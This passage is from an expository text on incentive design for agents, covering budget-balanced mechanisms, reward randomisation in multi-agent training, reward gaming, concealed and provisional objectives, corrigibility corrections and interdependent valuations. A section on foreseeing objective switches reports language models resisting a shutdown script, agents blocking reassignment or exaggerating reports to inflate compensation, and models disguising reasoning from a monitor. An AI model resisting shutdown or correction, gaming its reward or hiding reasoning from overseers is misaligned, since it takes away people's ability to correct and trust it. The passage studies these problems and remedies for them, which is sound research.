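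The best-known contract of this kind is the expected-externality mechanism, the scheme that two neighbours used earlier to decide whether to fell a tree. Kenneth Arrow published a version of it in 1979, as did d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979). As under Groves transfers, the principal chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value. Let gᵢ(rᵢ) be the total value that the other agents can expect from this outcome when agent i reports rᵢ, averaged over their possible types. Agent i receives

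tᵢ = gᵢ(rᵢ) − [1/(n − 1)] × (the sum of gⱼ(rⱼ) over the other agents j).

An agent's own report affects only the first term and the outcome, so if the others are honest, honesty is optimal on average for the same reason as under Groves transfers. The budget balances because the other n − 1 agents each pay an equal share of gᵢ. Funding gᵢ doesn't affect their incentives, because it depends only on agent i's report. A Groves transfer depends on the others' actual reports, so an agent that had to help fund it could have a reason to lie.

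Felling the tree is worth 2 or −1 to each neighbour with equal probability. A neighbour who knows their value is −1 expects to lose 0.25, while one who knows it is 2 expects to gain 1.75. Before learning their values, each neighbour therefore expects to gain (1.75 − 0.25)/2 = 0.75, so both are willing to sign.

#### Trade without a subsidy

The same change of timing avoids the impossibility of efficient bilateral trade. Take a buyer with value v and a seller with value w, both uniform between 0 and 1. They agree in advance to trade whenever v is greater than w. They also agree that, whether or not they trade, the buyer will pay the seller

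1/4 + (v² − w²)/2,

based on the values they report. This is the expected-externality payment, adjusted by a constant so that the traders share the gain equally. If the buyer reports r, it gets the object with probability r, which is worth vr on average, and its report adds r²/2 to its payment. The difference, vr − r²/2, is largest at r = v, so the buyer reports honestly. A similar calculation applies to the seller.

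Before learning their values, the traders each expect to gain 1/12, so together they expect the full 1/6 that trade can produce, instead of the earlier limit of 9/64. For example, if the buyer's value is 0.7 and the seller's is 0.5, they now trade, although they didn't when each named a price. The buyer pays the seller 0.37, so the buyer gains 0.33 and the seller loses 0.13.

As this example shows, the contract works only if it is binding. Once the buyer knows its value v, it expects to gain v²/2 − 1/12, which is negative if v is below about 0.41. The seller expects to lose if its value is above about 0.59. In about 65% of cases, at least one of them would want to leave after learning its own value. The principal could keep every type in the contract by giving each trader 1/12, at a total cost of 1/6, the same subsidy that efficient trade needed before.

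The agents in this design still act after learning their objectives, because that is when they report their types. The payments make them behave well, whereas the payoff swap relies on agents' ignorance. The early signature only stops agents from leaving.

#### Dependence on the right probabilities

The mechanism's weakness is that the principal has to know the probabilities to calculate the payments, which are averages. In the tree example, a neighbour who values felling at 2 receives 0.5 for reporting 2 and 1 for reporting −1. If this neighbour is 90% sure that the other also has a value of 2, it expects 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 from reporting honestly. It expects 0.9 × 2 + 1 = 2.8 from falsely reporting −1, because the tree will probably come down anyway. Both figures leave out the neighbour's own expected contribution, which doesn't depend on its report. Honesty is optimal only if the neighbour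 thinks the chance that the other has a value of 2 is 75% or less.

The basic result of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet assumes that an agent's type tells it nothing about the types of others. They also prove that an efficient and balanced mechanism exists under a weaker condition on beliefs when there are finitely many types. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, extends their approach to public goods whose value to everyone depends partly on a common shock, such as a change in the economy. But Hellwig proves that, with more than two participants, no mechanism that treats them alike can be efficient, balance its budget and keep honesty optimal even if the probabilities change. With many participants the budget imbalance can be small, so a large city could accept it in return for a mechanism that depends less on estimated probabilities.

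### Training with uncertain social preferences

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) trained agents with uncertainty about objectives, aiming for agents that would cooperate without letting defectors exploit them. Agents trained only with cooperators would never have seen a defection and might respond badly to one.

At the start of each training episode, a program divided the agents into random groups and drew random weights that set how each member's reward was shared within the group. An agent in a pair might keep 60% of its own reward and get 40% of its partner's. Each agent saw these weights with random noise added, and knew how noisy its own information was but not what the others had seen. An agent unsure whether another is a friend has a reason to watch what the other does and respond to it, which is the behaviour Baker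 hoped to produce. In the tests after training, every agent kept its whole reward and knew this for certain.

#### Results in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The main test was a prisoner's dilemma that had a 90% chance of continuing after each round during training. Each agent received 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 4 and the other lost 2. Agents trained only on their own rewards learned to always defect. Agents trained with random, uncertain weights learned to cooperate with each other, and they defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. They learned to cooperate sooner when the maximum noise was higher.

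In further tests, the agents always defected when both saw the same noisy weights. When they had equally noisy but separate information, they cooperated but were easier to exploit. Baker also found it crucial that agents sometimes played against earlier versions of themselves during training.

In comments published by NeurIPS (2020), a reviewer asked why agents should keep cooperating once they know they are selfish. Repeated play is a plausible answer. As in the CoopEval games, the threat of losing a partner's cooperation makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium for selfish agents. Mutual cooperation is worth 20 on average, against 4 for defecting immediately, but ordinary training failed to find it.

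The threshold for a payoff swap cannot explain the result. With these payoffs, cooperation is dominant in a single round if an agent keeps at most two thirds of its own reward. But under Baker's sampling rules, two agents are in separate groups half the time and keep their full rewards. When they are in the same group, they keep half on average. An agent with no information would therefore expect to keep 75%, too much for cooperation to be worthwhile in a single round. The random weights seem to have helped by exposing agents to partners who behaved in different ways. There is no reason to expect the trained agents to cooperate in a one-shot game when they know their rewards are their own.

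#### Groups, teams and familiar games

Baker also tested whether agents would consider how others had treated third parties. Three agents took turns playing in pairs while the third watched. An agent that had only watched until the last round usually defected against a constant defector and cooperated with a constant cooperator. In a harder test, agents had to distinguish between a constant defector and a partner they had built up trust with. They cooperated more with the trusted partner, but their performance was far from perfect.

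In a game called Prisoner's Buddy, five agents each chose a partner or sat out. Two agents that chose each other gained 2 each. If an agent chose another that did not choose it back, the first lost 2 and the second gained 1. Selfishly trained agents formed no pairs and earned nothing, while agents trained with uncertain weights formed pairs that often lasted for most of the episode.

Oasis was a more complicated simulation with three agents and enough food for two. When the weights were uncertain, two agents often kept the third away from the food, and a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. Total reward was higher than under selfish training, but a reviewer reasonably asked in what sense this outcome was good. Agents assigned to fixed teams from the start did better still, so the method did not reach the best available result.

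Baker's agents also learned to cooperate in versions of Clean Up and Harvest, where selfish agents again did badly. The uncertainty was unimportant in these two games, since training with random weights that the agents could see exactly was enough. The benefit evidently came from sharing rewards in varying amounts.

According to the NeurIPS meta-review, two reviewers considered the paper groundbreaking and two thought it was not ready for publication. The critics wanted a theoretical justification and comparisons with other methods, since the experiments used only selfish training as a baseline. The meta-reviewer also found it unclear how robust the method was. These criticisms are fair, because the experiments show that the training can work in several games, but not when it will work or whether a simpler method would do as well.

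*Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) reports a related but less successful attempt in Agar.io, a game in which players can hunt together or attack each other. The researchers drew new reward weights at the start of each episode and trained one program to respond to them. Training was very unstable, and the program behaved almost the same whatever the weights were. The researchers thought it might have concentrated on the weights that made rewards easiest to earn. Training separate programs, each with fixed weights, worked better. The agents knew their weights, so this was not a direct test of Baker's method, but it suggests that randomising rewards does not reliably produce agents that adapt to them.

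### When uncertainty reduces cooperation

Uncertainty about payoffs can also make agents less cooperative. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) trained ten learning agents to play a public goods game in pairs. Each player had 4 coins and could contribute all of them or none. The game multiplied the contributions by a factor f and split the result equally. Each player's contribution of 4 coins returned 2f coins to that player, so contributing was in its own interest only if f was above 2. Contributing raised the pair's total whenever f was above 1.

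In one condition the agents knew f exactly, and in another they saw it with random noise that had a standard deviation of 2.

| Factor f | Selfish best choice | Cooperation, f known | Cooperation, f uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Keep the coins | 0% | 9% |
| 1.0 | Keep the coins | 2% | 12% |
| 1.5 | Keep the coins | 78% | 16% |
| 3.5 | Contribute | 98% | 40% |

The fall at 1.5 partly moves agents towards the selfish optimum, because agents that knew f were already contributing against their own interest. Orzan and colleagues note that their learning method does not guarantee an equilibrium. The fall at 3.5 is a real failure, since contributing was best for both the agent and its partner.

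Noise explains only part of the drop. During training, f varied evenly between 0.5 and 3.5, averaging 2. A selfish agent that made the best use of its noisy information would contribute whenever the value it saw was above 2. It would contribute about 77% of the time when f was 3.5 and 40% when f was 1.5, much more than the trained agents did.

The agents in this experiment were uncertain about the payoff from cooperating, but they always knew that they would receive their own payoff, so their uncertainty gave them no stake in their partner's. A possible swap would have given them one. Orzan and colleagues also tested an extra reward based on what an agent would get if it played against an agent like itself, similar to the moral question in the experiment on selling defective goods. When agents were uncertain about f, the extra reward raised cooperation from 40% to 78% when f was 3.5 and from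 16% to 45% when it was 1.5. But it also raised cooperation from 9% to 31% when f was 0.5, where every contribution reduced the total payoff.

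## Concealed and provisional objectives

Agents with role uncertainty don't know whose payoff they will receive. A principal can also hide from an agent which actions will earn rewards, or give it an objective that the principal plans to replace. Principals conceal objectives mainly to stop agents from gaming a known reward, and they use provisional objectives mainly to make hard tasks easier to learn. But an agent that expects its objective to change may try to prevent the change, unless the principal compensates the agent.

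### Lotteries, silence and lies

Suppose an agent can work on task A or task B, and the principal will reward only one of them. The principal can announce a lottery, such as a coin toss after the work is finished. It can choose a task in advance and keep the choice secret. Or it can lie, saying it will reward A when it has decided on B. With a lottery, the agent knows the probabilities but not the result. If the principal keeps its choice secret, the agent has to estimate the probabilities, perhaps from what the principal rewarded in the past. If the principal lies, it is trying to make the agent's estimate wrong.

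A principal can reveal a concealed objective by staying silent. If it names the task whenever it is A and otherwise says nothing, agents soon learn that silence means B.

Lying has a similar limit. If an agent knows how often the principal makes each statement and how often each statement is true, the principal can mislead it on a particular occasion but not on average. Suppose the principal rewards A 60% of the time and B otherwise. It says "A" whenever it is going to reward A, and also half the time when it is going to reward B. It says "A" 80% of the time, and 60/80 = 75% of those statements are true. An agent that hears "A" is 75% confident in A, and one that hears "B" is certain of B. The agent's average confidence in A is 0.8 × 75% = 60%, which is how often the principal rewards A.

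A principal that lies occasionally can still change what the agent does. If the agent works on A only when it is at least 75% sure, it will now do so 80% of the time. If the principal stayed silent, the agent would be only 60% sure and would never work on A. The same would happen if the principal said "A" every time.

Breaking promises likewise saves the principal nothing once agents expect it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a bonus of just over 2 makes cooperation dominant. If risk-neutral agents have learned that the principal pays only half the time, it has to promise just over 4, so its average payment is still just over 2.

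A principal can gain from breaking promises only until agents stop trusting it. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 5 to the principal and costs it 4 in bonuses, for a profit of 1 per round. If it refuses to pay and the agents never trust it again, it keeps the whole 5 once and earns nothing afterwards. With a 90% chance of another round each time, paying has an expected total value of 10, so honesty is better. Below 80%, cheating is better, and agents who understand the principal's position should not believe the promise. Deception works best on agents that cannot learn from earlier cases, such as copies of a program that keep no memory of previous tasks.

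### Gaming a known reward

An agent games a reward when it raises the measured result at the expense of what the principal wants. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why this is so common. When a job has several parts, a reward for one part affects how the agent divides its effort as well as how hard it works. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and other things the tests do not measure.

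Suppose a teacher is happy to work 10 hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how those hours are split between tested skills and everything else. The value of the teaching is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. If the school asks for an even split, the value is 5 × 5 = 25. If it pays any bonus for test scores, however small, the teacher gains by moving every hour to tested skills. The teacher may now work 12 hours, but the value is 12 × 0 = 0. The school should therefore pay a fixed wage, even if the tests are accurate and the teacher doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for jobs in which the unmeasured part is essential and the agent cares only about its total effort.

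They use similar reasoning to explain why fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically receive no incentive pay. A franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it, whereas a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it. Another remedy is to split the job, so that one worker does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for a fixed wage.

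### Hiding which task will pay

Concealment can help when the principal can measure both tasks but doesn't know which one the agent finds easier. Jeremy Bentham argued as early as 1830 that candidates who cannot predict which part of a syllabus an examination will cover have to study all of it. When measures are public, agents can game them. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) gives the example of American law schools, some of which responded to a published ranking formula by cutting full-time places to raise their median test scores and creating jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures.

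In Ederer and colleagues' model, an agent puts effort e into the task it finds easier and h into the other, at a cost of (e + λh)²/2, where λ is greater than 1. The principal wants both tasks done. If it pays the same rate for both, the agent does only the easier one. If it pays more for one task, it corrects the balance for agents who find that task harder but worsens it for the others. Offering a choice of contracts fails too, because agents prefer the contract that pays more for the task they find easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of transparent contracts with constant rates can induce both types of agent to work on both tasks.

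An opaque scheme instead pays β per unit for one task and kβ for the other, where k is less than 1, and a coin toss after the work decides which task gets the higher rate. A risk-averse agent then spreads its effort as a form of insurance. If it works on both tasks, its choices satisfy

e + λh = β(1 + k)/(1 + λ) and exp[rβ(1 − k)(e − h)] = (λ − k)/(1 − kλ),

where r measures its dislike of risk.

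For example, suppose the harder task costs 20% more effort (λ = 1.2), only the task chosen by the toss pays (k = 0), β = 2.2 and r = 1. Then e + 1.2h = 1 and exp[2.2(e − h)] = 1.2, which gives e ≈ 0.50 and h ≈ 0.42. The agent earns 1.10 if the easier task pays and 0.92 if the harder one does. Extra money is worth 1.2 times as much to the agent when the harder task pays, which exactly offsets that task's higher cost. A risk-neutral agent would expect 1.1 per unit from either task and would do only the easier one.

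Suppose the principal values the agent's larger effort at 1 per unit and the smaller one at 3. The opaque scheme then produces a value of 1.75. The principal keeps about 1.25 after compensating the agent 0.5 for its effort and about 0.004 for the risk that the lottery adds. If the agent does only its easier task, the principal keeps at most 0.5. With the best transparent menu, one of the two types does balanced work, and the principal keeps less than 1.08 on average.

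These figures assume that the principal measures performance without error. Measurement error makes the agent's pay uncertain, and the agent wants compensation for that risk too. This compensation rises with the square of the pay rate. To get the same total effort, the opaque scheme pays 2.2 per unit, while a transparent contract for the agent's favourite task pays 1, so measurement error costs the principal nearly five times as much under the opaque scheme.

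Ederer and colleagues show that opacity is worse than transparency if any of the following holds:

- The principal knows which task the agent finds easier.
- The agent finds both tasks equally easy.
- The agent is not risk-averse enough to work on both tasks.
- The principal's desire for balance is weaker than the agent's preference for one task (in the example, if it valued the smaller effort at less than 1.2).

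Opacity works best when the agent only slightly prefers one task to the other, when a very risk-averse agent faces little measurement error, or when the errors on the two tasks are small or closely correlated. In the limit, the principal does as well as if it knew which task the agent found easier.

The principal can also announce the two possible pay schedules without committing to a coin toss, and choose between them after seeing the results. It will then choose the cheaper one, which pays more for the task the agent neglected. That gives the agent a stronger reason to balance its efforts, and the principal does at least as well as with the lottery. The principal hasn't lied, but the agent has to trust it to keep to the two schedules.

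The argument for opacity depends on keeping contracts simple. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated transparent contract could give the same incentives more cheaply, but consider such contracts too hard to describe and understand. That difficulty matters less when the agent is a program. Most learning programs also maximise expected reward, so they are risk-neutral and the lottery would not make them balance their efforts. A principal that writes a program's reward could instead base it on the smaller of the two results.

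### Learning one objective before another

A provisional objective can help an agent learn a task that it would otherwise give up on. Suppose a robot arm earns 10 for moving a cube and loses 1 per attempt for jerky movement. A beginner that succeeds once in 20 attempts averages 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so it does better by staying still. If the principal adds the penalty only once the robot succeeds 95% of the time, the robot still averages 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, so it has good reason to keep moving and to learn to move smoothly.

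Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, tested this two-stage approach, known as a reward curriculum, on simulated robots. The full reward was (1 − w) times a task reward plus w times a reward for desirable behaviour, such as smooth or efficient movement. Training began with w = 0. When progress on the task levelled off, the program gradually raised w to its target. It stored both parts of the reward for every step, so it could rescore old experience with the new weights and reuse it. The researchers found this reuse important for stable learning.

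| Test | Measure | Full reward from the start | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks with a robot arm, w = 0.25 | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Mobile robot | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Twelve movement tasks | Task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| Twelve movement tasks | Full reward | 0.637 | 0.690 |

The curriculum lowered the task reward on one of the twelve movement tasks. It also lowered the full reward in some other cases, mostly where agents without the curriculum had collected the behaviour reward without learning the task. Success rates dropped at higher values of w, though they stayed above those of ordinary training. Each result comes from only three random seeds per setting, but the gain with the robot arm is large.

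In these experiments the first objective was part of the final one, but a switch is riskier when the two conflict. In *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias*, Yang, Meyer and de Nijs (2025) trained teams of three marines to fight scripted opponents in the video game StarCraft. The true reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, which was too sparse for the agents to learn from. The provisional reward was for damaging the enemy, which gave the marines no reason to protect themselves, and teams trained on it alone won about half their fights. Switching to the true reward midway could destabilise learning, so they instead trained a separate policy for each reward, along with a controller that learned from wins alone which policy to use at each step. These teams won close to 100% of their fights, as did teams trained with an earlier method that also used a separate policy for each objective.

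#### What the first objective leaves behind

An agent that does well on its second objective may still value things it learned to pursue under the first. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small neural networks to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of each network to find a second object. They put the resulting 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first. Some objects had colours or shapes the agents had never seen in training.

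The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object, calculated separately for each agent, predicted which object that agent would choose more often. The agents still valued features of the first goal after the second stage of training, even when the second goal did not share them.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new ones. If both goals were crosses, for example, going to crosses already earned the reward in the second stage, so the agent had little reason to learn the new colour. Reversing the order of two such goals could considerably change the agent's final preferences.

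These were small networks in simple mazes, so the effect may be much stronger or weaker in larger systems. Good results in the second stage cannot rule it out, because an agent can reach the new goal while still valuing features of the old one. The principal therefore has to test the agent in unfamiliar settings. It would also be sensible to choose a first objective that does little harm if it persists, such as moving a cube successfully rather than damaging the enemy at any cost to oneself.

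### An agent that foresees the switch

The learning programs in these experiments did not anticipate their new rewards. An agent that can plan ahead may see that a change of objective, or in the extreme case a shutdown, will make its present objective harder to achieve, and so try to prevent it.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all released in 2025, managed to continue with the problems 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Another team stopped the resistance in three leading models by also telling them how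 to carry out the shutdown. Thorstad argues that the models had simply tried to finish the task they were given, and that such results are weak evidence about cases where resistance would cause serious harm. That seems a fair reading of these experiments, but some objectives give no weight to instructions, and clearer instructions would not help with agents that have such objectives.

#### Paying for what the switch costs

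Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed compensating the agent for exactly what it loses. He imagined an AI with unknown motives and a guard ready to blow it up if it turns on people. The AI has a reason to seize the detonator first, unless it values being destroyed as highly as succeeding. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, worked out a version of this proposal for an agent with a shutdown button. They use "corrigibility" to mean cooperating with attempts at correction.

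In a general version of their model, the agent takes an action a, the principal either changes the agent's objective from U to U′ or leaves it alone, and the agent then acts again. Its payoff is U if there is no change and U′ + f(a) if there is one, where

f(a) = E[U | no change, a] − E[U′ | change, a].

The first term pays the agent what it would have expected without the change, and the second takes away what it expects to earn under the new objective. After a change, the agent's expected payoff is therefore

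E[U′ | change, a] + f(a) = E[U | no change, a],

the same as without a change. The probability of a change drops out, so the agent has no reason to raise or lower it. Nor can the agent influence f(a) once the change has happened, because it depends only on the earlier action. From then on, the agent simply maximises U′.

Suppose a delivery robot can earn 10 from deliveries, and there is a 50% chance that the principal will reassign it to cleaning, where it can earn 4. The robot can block the reassignment, practise cleaning or remove its cleaning brush to save weight.

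| First action | Earnings if it still delivers | Earnings if it cleans | Average without correction | Correction if reassigned | Average with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just deliver | 10 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Block reassignment | 9 | – | 9 | – | 9 |
| Practise cleaning | 9 | 8 | 8.5 | 1 | 9 |
| Remove the brush | 10.1 | 0 | 5.05 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

Without the correction, the robot's best action is to block the reassignment, but the correction makes blocking worse than just delivering. If cleaning had a reward of 15, the reassignment would increase the robot's reward before the correction, which would be −5.

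Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give an example of an agent that neglects its current objective to prepare for its next one. A robot at a concert checks people at the door and gives wristbands to those old enough to drink. Later it earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Over the evening, its average reward per person is about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody. A correction to its reward when it moves from the door to the bar cancels the gain from extra wristbands, so it does the first job properly and then the second.

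#### How the correction fails

The last row of the robot's table shows one failure. Removing the brush adds only 0.1 to deliveries and makes the robot useless for cleaning, yet the correction makes this the robot's best action. The correction replaces everything the robot can no longer earn by cleaning, so before the reassignment the robot acts as though it will always deliver. For the same reason, it will not practise cleaning. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent that writes software for heavy machinery would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command. They note that another version of the correction by Armstrong avoids this failure but still leads agents to take bad gambles, as if their beliefs were wrong.

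The correction can also give an agent a reason to trigger the change itself. In another example from Soares and colleagues, an agent will receive 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it can build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U | no change] rises to 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after tails too. The agent therefore prefers to build the arm, although the arm doesn't affect the coin. Soares and colleagues suggest that the correction might instead use what would have happened without the button press, but they leave this to later work.

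Exact indifference is also fragile. If blocking the reassignment did not reduce its reward, the delivery robot would have no reason to choose either way, and *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) notes that the behaviour of an exactly indifferent agent is often undefined. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that an agent would lose nothing by deleting the correction from its own program. They propose subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new objective. If the principal let the delivery robot keep 1% of its cleaning reward, the robot would average 10.04 after a reassignment and would have a small reason to prefer being reassigned.

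Finally, someone has to estimate how much the agent would have earned under its present objective. Armstrong thought that people would probably be unable to sort the possible outcomes as needed, and that leaving the sorting to the AI could be dangerous. If the principal relies on the agent's report, the agent gains by exaggerating, because each extra unit it claims adds one unit to the correction.

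#### Rewarding an agent for accepting changes

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, uses a different calculation. The principal first gives the agent a way to refuse any change without penalty. For each action, the principal then gives the agent the reward it could expect under its original objective if it took that action and refused all changes, plus a small bonus if it accepts changes. The agent considers only this immediate reward. If the bonus is 0.5, the delivery robot gets 10 for delivering and refusing, 10.5 for delivering and accepting, and at most 9.5 for blocking the reassignment, so it delivers and accepts.

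This approach also removes the reason to build the arm in the coin example. If the agent refuses the shutdown, pressing the button achieves nothing, so building the arm leaves the agent's expected reward at 5. But the approach does not stop the agent from removing the cleaning brush, because doing so still raises the value of deliveries from 10 to 10.1, and the agent receives the same bonus for accepting a job it can no longer do.

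Hudson reports that the method made agents accept changes in simple grid worlds. A prompt-only version made language models much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that could have them shut down. The method still needs a good estimate of the reward for each action, and it does not discourage an agent from preventing changes when it loses no reward by doing so. Hudson therefore advises designers to ensure that an agent always loses at least a little reward for interfering with the channel for changes.

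## Deciding first and paying once payoffs are known

A principal can also choose an outcome first and settle the payments later, after the agents have seen what the outcome was worth to them. The delay helps when values are interdependent, meaning that one agent's payoff depends on information another agent holds. For example, a seller may know how well a used truck runs, while the buyer will find out only by driving it. The mechanisms discussed earlier mostly assumed private values, where each agent knows what every outcome is worth to it.

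### A drilling site and two companies

Suppose a government wants to give a drilling site to whichever of two companies would gain more from it. Only company 1, which has surveyed the site, knows the value of the oil, q, and the value of its own advantages there, c, such as a nearby pipeline. The site is worth q + c to company 1. Company 2 could extract only half the oil but could also use the site as a depot worth 10, so the site is worth 10 + q/2 to company 2. The table shows two possible survey results.

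| Survey result | Value to company 1 | Value to company 2 | Efficient owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 4, c = 10 | 14 | 12 | Company 1 |
| q = 14, c = 2 | 16 | 17 | Company 2 |

Company 1 values the site more after the second result than after the first, but it should get the site only after the first. No payment can bring this about. Let p be how much more company 1 pays when it gets the site than when it doesn't. There can be only one such price, because company 1 would always pick the cheapest report that led to a given decision. Company 1 must be willing to take the site after the first result, so p can be at most 14. It must also be willing to give up the site after the second, so p must be at least 16.

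Groves transfers pay each agent the value that the others receive. They don't help if the government makes them immediately, because it would have to calculate company 2's value from company 1's report. After the first result, company 1 could claim that q is 18 and c is 0. The government would then give the site to company 2, calculate that it was worth 10 + 9 = 19 to company 2, and pay company 1 that amount, which is more than the 14 company 1 would have gained from getting the site.

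A single price can't always allocate the site correctly when only company 1 knows q and c. If everyone knew that c was 2, company 1 should get the site whenever q is above 16, and a price of 18 would make it take the site in exactly those cases. When the government knows neither number, company 1 should get the site when q/2 + c is above 10, but it takes the site when q + c is above the price p. On a graph of q against c, these two boundaries are lines with different slopes, and changing p shifts the second line without changing its slope.

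Jehiel and Moldovanu (1998), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, prove that the problem is general. In their main model, each agent has a separate private signal about each outcome, and that signal can affect everybody's payoff from the outcome. Suppose one unit more of an agent's signal about outcome k changes its own payoff by aₖ and total welfare by Aₖ. An efficient and incentive-compatible mechanism can exist only if

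aₖ/aₘ = Aₖ/Aₘ

for any two outcomes k and m that both have some chance of being efficient. This holds for private values, where aₖ equals Aₖ, and also when each signal affects all the agents equally. Almost any other numbers violate it. In one of their examples, efficiency is impossible however weakly an agent's value depends on what the other knows.

This result is harsher than the impossibility of efficient trade between a buyer and a seller, which a large enough subsidy can overcome. A subsidy would not help here, because Jehiel and Moldovanu already don't require the budget to balance or the agents to take part voluntarily.

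The theorem has limits. Efficiency is possible if each agent has only one number to report and that number matters most to the agent in the same outcomes where it matters most to total welfare. The theorem also assumes that the agents' signals are independent. If company 2 had done its own survey, the government could compare the two reports. *Efficient Auction Mechanisms with Interdependent Valuations and Multidimensional Signals* finds that, when bidders' information is related in this way, a modified Vickrey auction with payments to the bidders is efficient under broad conditions. Zik's *Efficient allocation with informational externalities* shows that a seller can also reach efficiency if the buyers' signals arrive over time instead of all at once.

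### Waiting for the payoffs

Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, kept the independent signals but changed the timing of the payments. The resulting two-stage Groves mechanism has four steps:

1. Each agent reports its signal.
2. The principal chooses the outcome that would maximise welfare if the reports were true.
3. Each agent observes its payoff from this outcome and reports it.
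4. Agent i receives tᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ ûⱼ − hᵢ, where ûⱼ is the payoff that agent j reported and hᵢ is an amount whose average agent i cannot influence.

In the drilling example, company 1 now receives whatever company 2 reports having gained from the site. The table shows company 1's total payoff before subtracting a fixed fee.

| Survey result | Company 1 is honest | Company 1 lies and changes the decision |
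|---|---|---|
| q = 4, c = 10 | 14 (it gets the site) | 12 (company 2 gets the site) |
| q = 14, c = 2 | 17 (company 2 gets the site) | 16 (it gets the site) |

Honesty is now best after both results. Claiming that q is 18 when it is really 4 no longer helps, because company 2 would gain only 12 from the site and would report 12, whatever company 1 had predicted.

The general argument is the same as for one-stage Groves transfers, except that the other agents now report payoffs they have actually received. If they are honest in both stages, agent i's total payoff is again welfare minus an amount that it cannot influence on average, so it does best to report its true signal. In the second stage, agent i's report affects only the other agents' transfers, so it gains nothing by lying.

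Honesty is a dominant strategy under one-stage Groves transfers with private values, but here it is only an equilibrium. The principal combines everyone's signals to work out what each outcome is worth, so if one agent has lied about its signal, another might do better by telling a lie that offsets the first.

A suitable choice of hᵢ also balances the budget. Kunimoto and Zhang (2020), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, set out the version for two agents, where

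h₁ = ½[W(r) − W₁(r₁) + W₂(r₂)] and h₂ = ½[W(r) − W₂(r₂) + W₁(r₁)].

Here W(r) is the welfare that the first-stage reports predict. W₁(r₁) is the average of this prediction over agent 2's possible signals when agent 1 reports r₁, and W₂(r₂) is the corresponding average for agent 2. If agent 2 is honest, W(r) equals W₁(r₁) on average whatever agent 1 reports, so these two terms cancel on average and leave only W₂(r₂), which agent 1 cannot control. The amounts h₁ and h₂ add up to W(r). When everyone is honest, the reported payoffs also add up to W(r), so the transfers sum to zero.

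### How reliable is the second report?

An agent neither gains nor loses by reporting its realised payoff honestly. Theorists usually assume that an indifferent agent tells the truth, and this scheme relies heavily on that assumption. Suppose company 2 gets the site after the second survey result and gains 17. If it reports 100, the government pays company 1 an extra 83, which the companies can share. If company 2 has a grudge, it could report 0 and cost its rival 17. The principal can avoid this problem if it can measure the payoffs itself, for example by metering the oil.

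The agents also have to learn their payoffs before the principal settles the final payments. Kunimoto and Zhang mention jobs where an employer discovers how good a worker is and then upgrades the contract, as universities do when they grant tenure. They contrast this with a work of art whose value to the owner depends on how much other people appreciate it, which the owner may not learn from owning it. A drilling site is also a hard case because its value may take decades to become clear, and by then the owner may have sold it or gone bankrupt.

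If the same agents return every day, the principal can check their later reports against their earlier ones. Satchidanandan and Dahleh (2022), in *Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Repeated Stochastic Games*, design such a scheme for electricity markets. Customers who may be asked to cut their consumption do not know a day ahead what doing so will cost them, so they first report the probabilities of different costs. The operator makes its plans, and the customers report their actual costs the next day. A customer who gave a 70% chance of low costs but reports low costs on only 40% of days pays a penalty, because the gap is larger than the scheme allows.

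Satchidanandan and Dahleh prove that honesty on almost all days is then best for each customer whatever the others do, provided no customer follows a strategy that would bankrupt them. The customers are uncertain about their own costs and don't hold information about one another's, so the scheme solves a different problem from Mezzetti's, but it does make agents' payoffs depend on their own second reports. It relies on checking a record built up over many days, which a government selling a single drilling site doesn't have.

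### Buyers and sellers who can walk away

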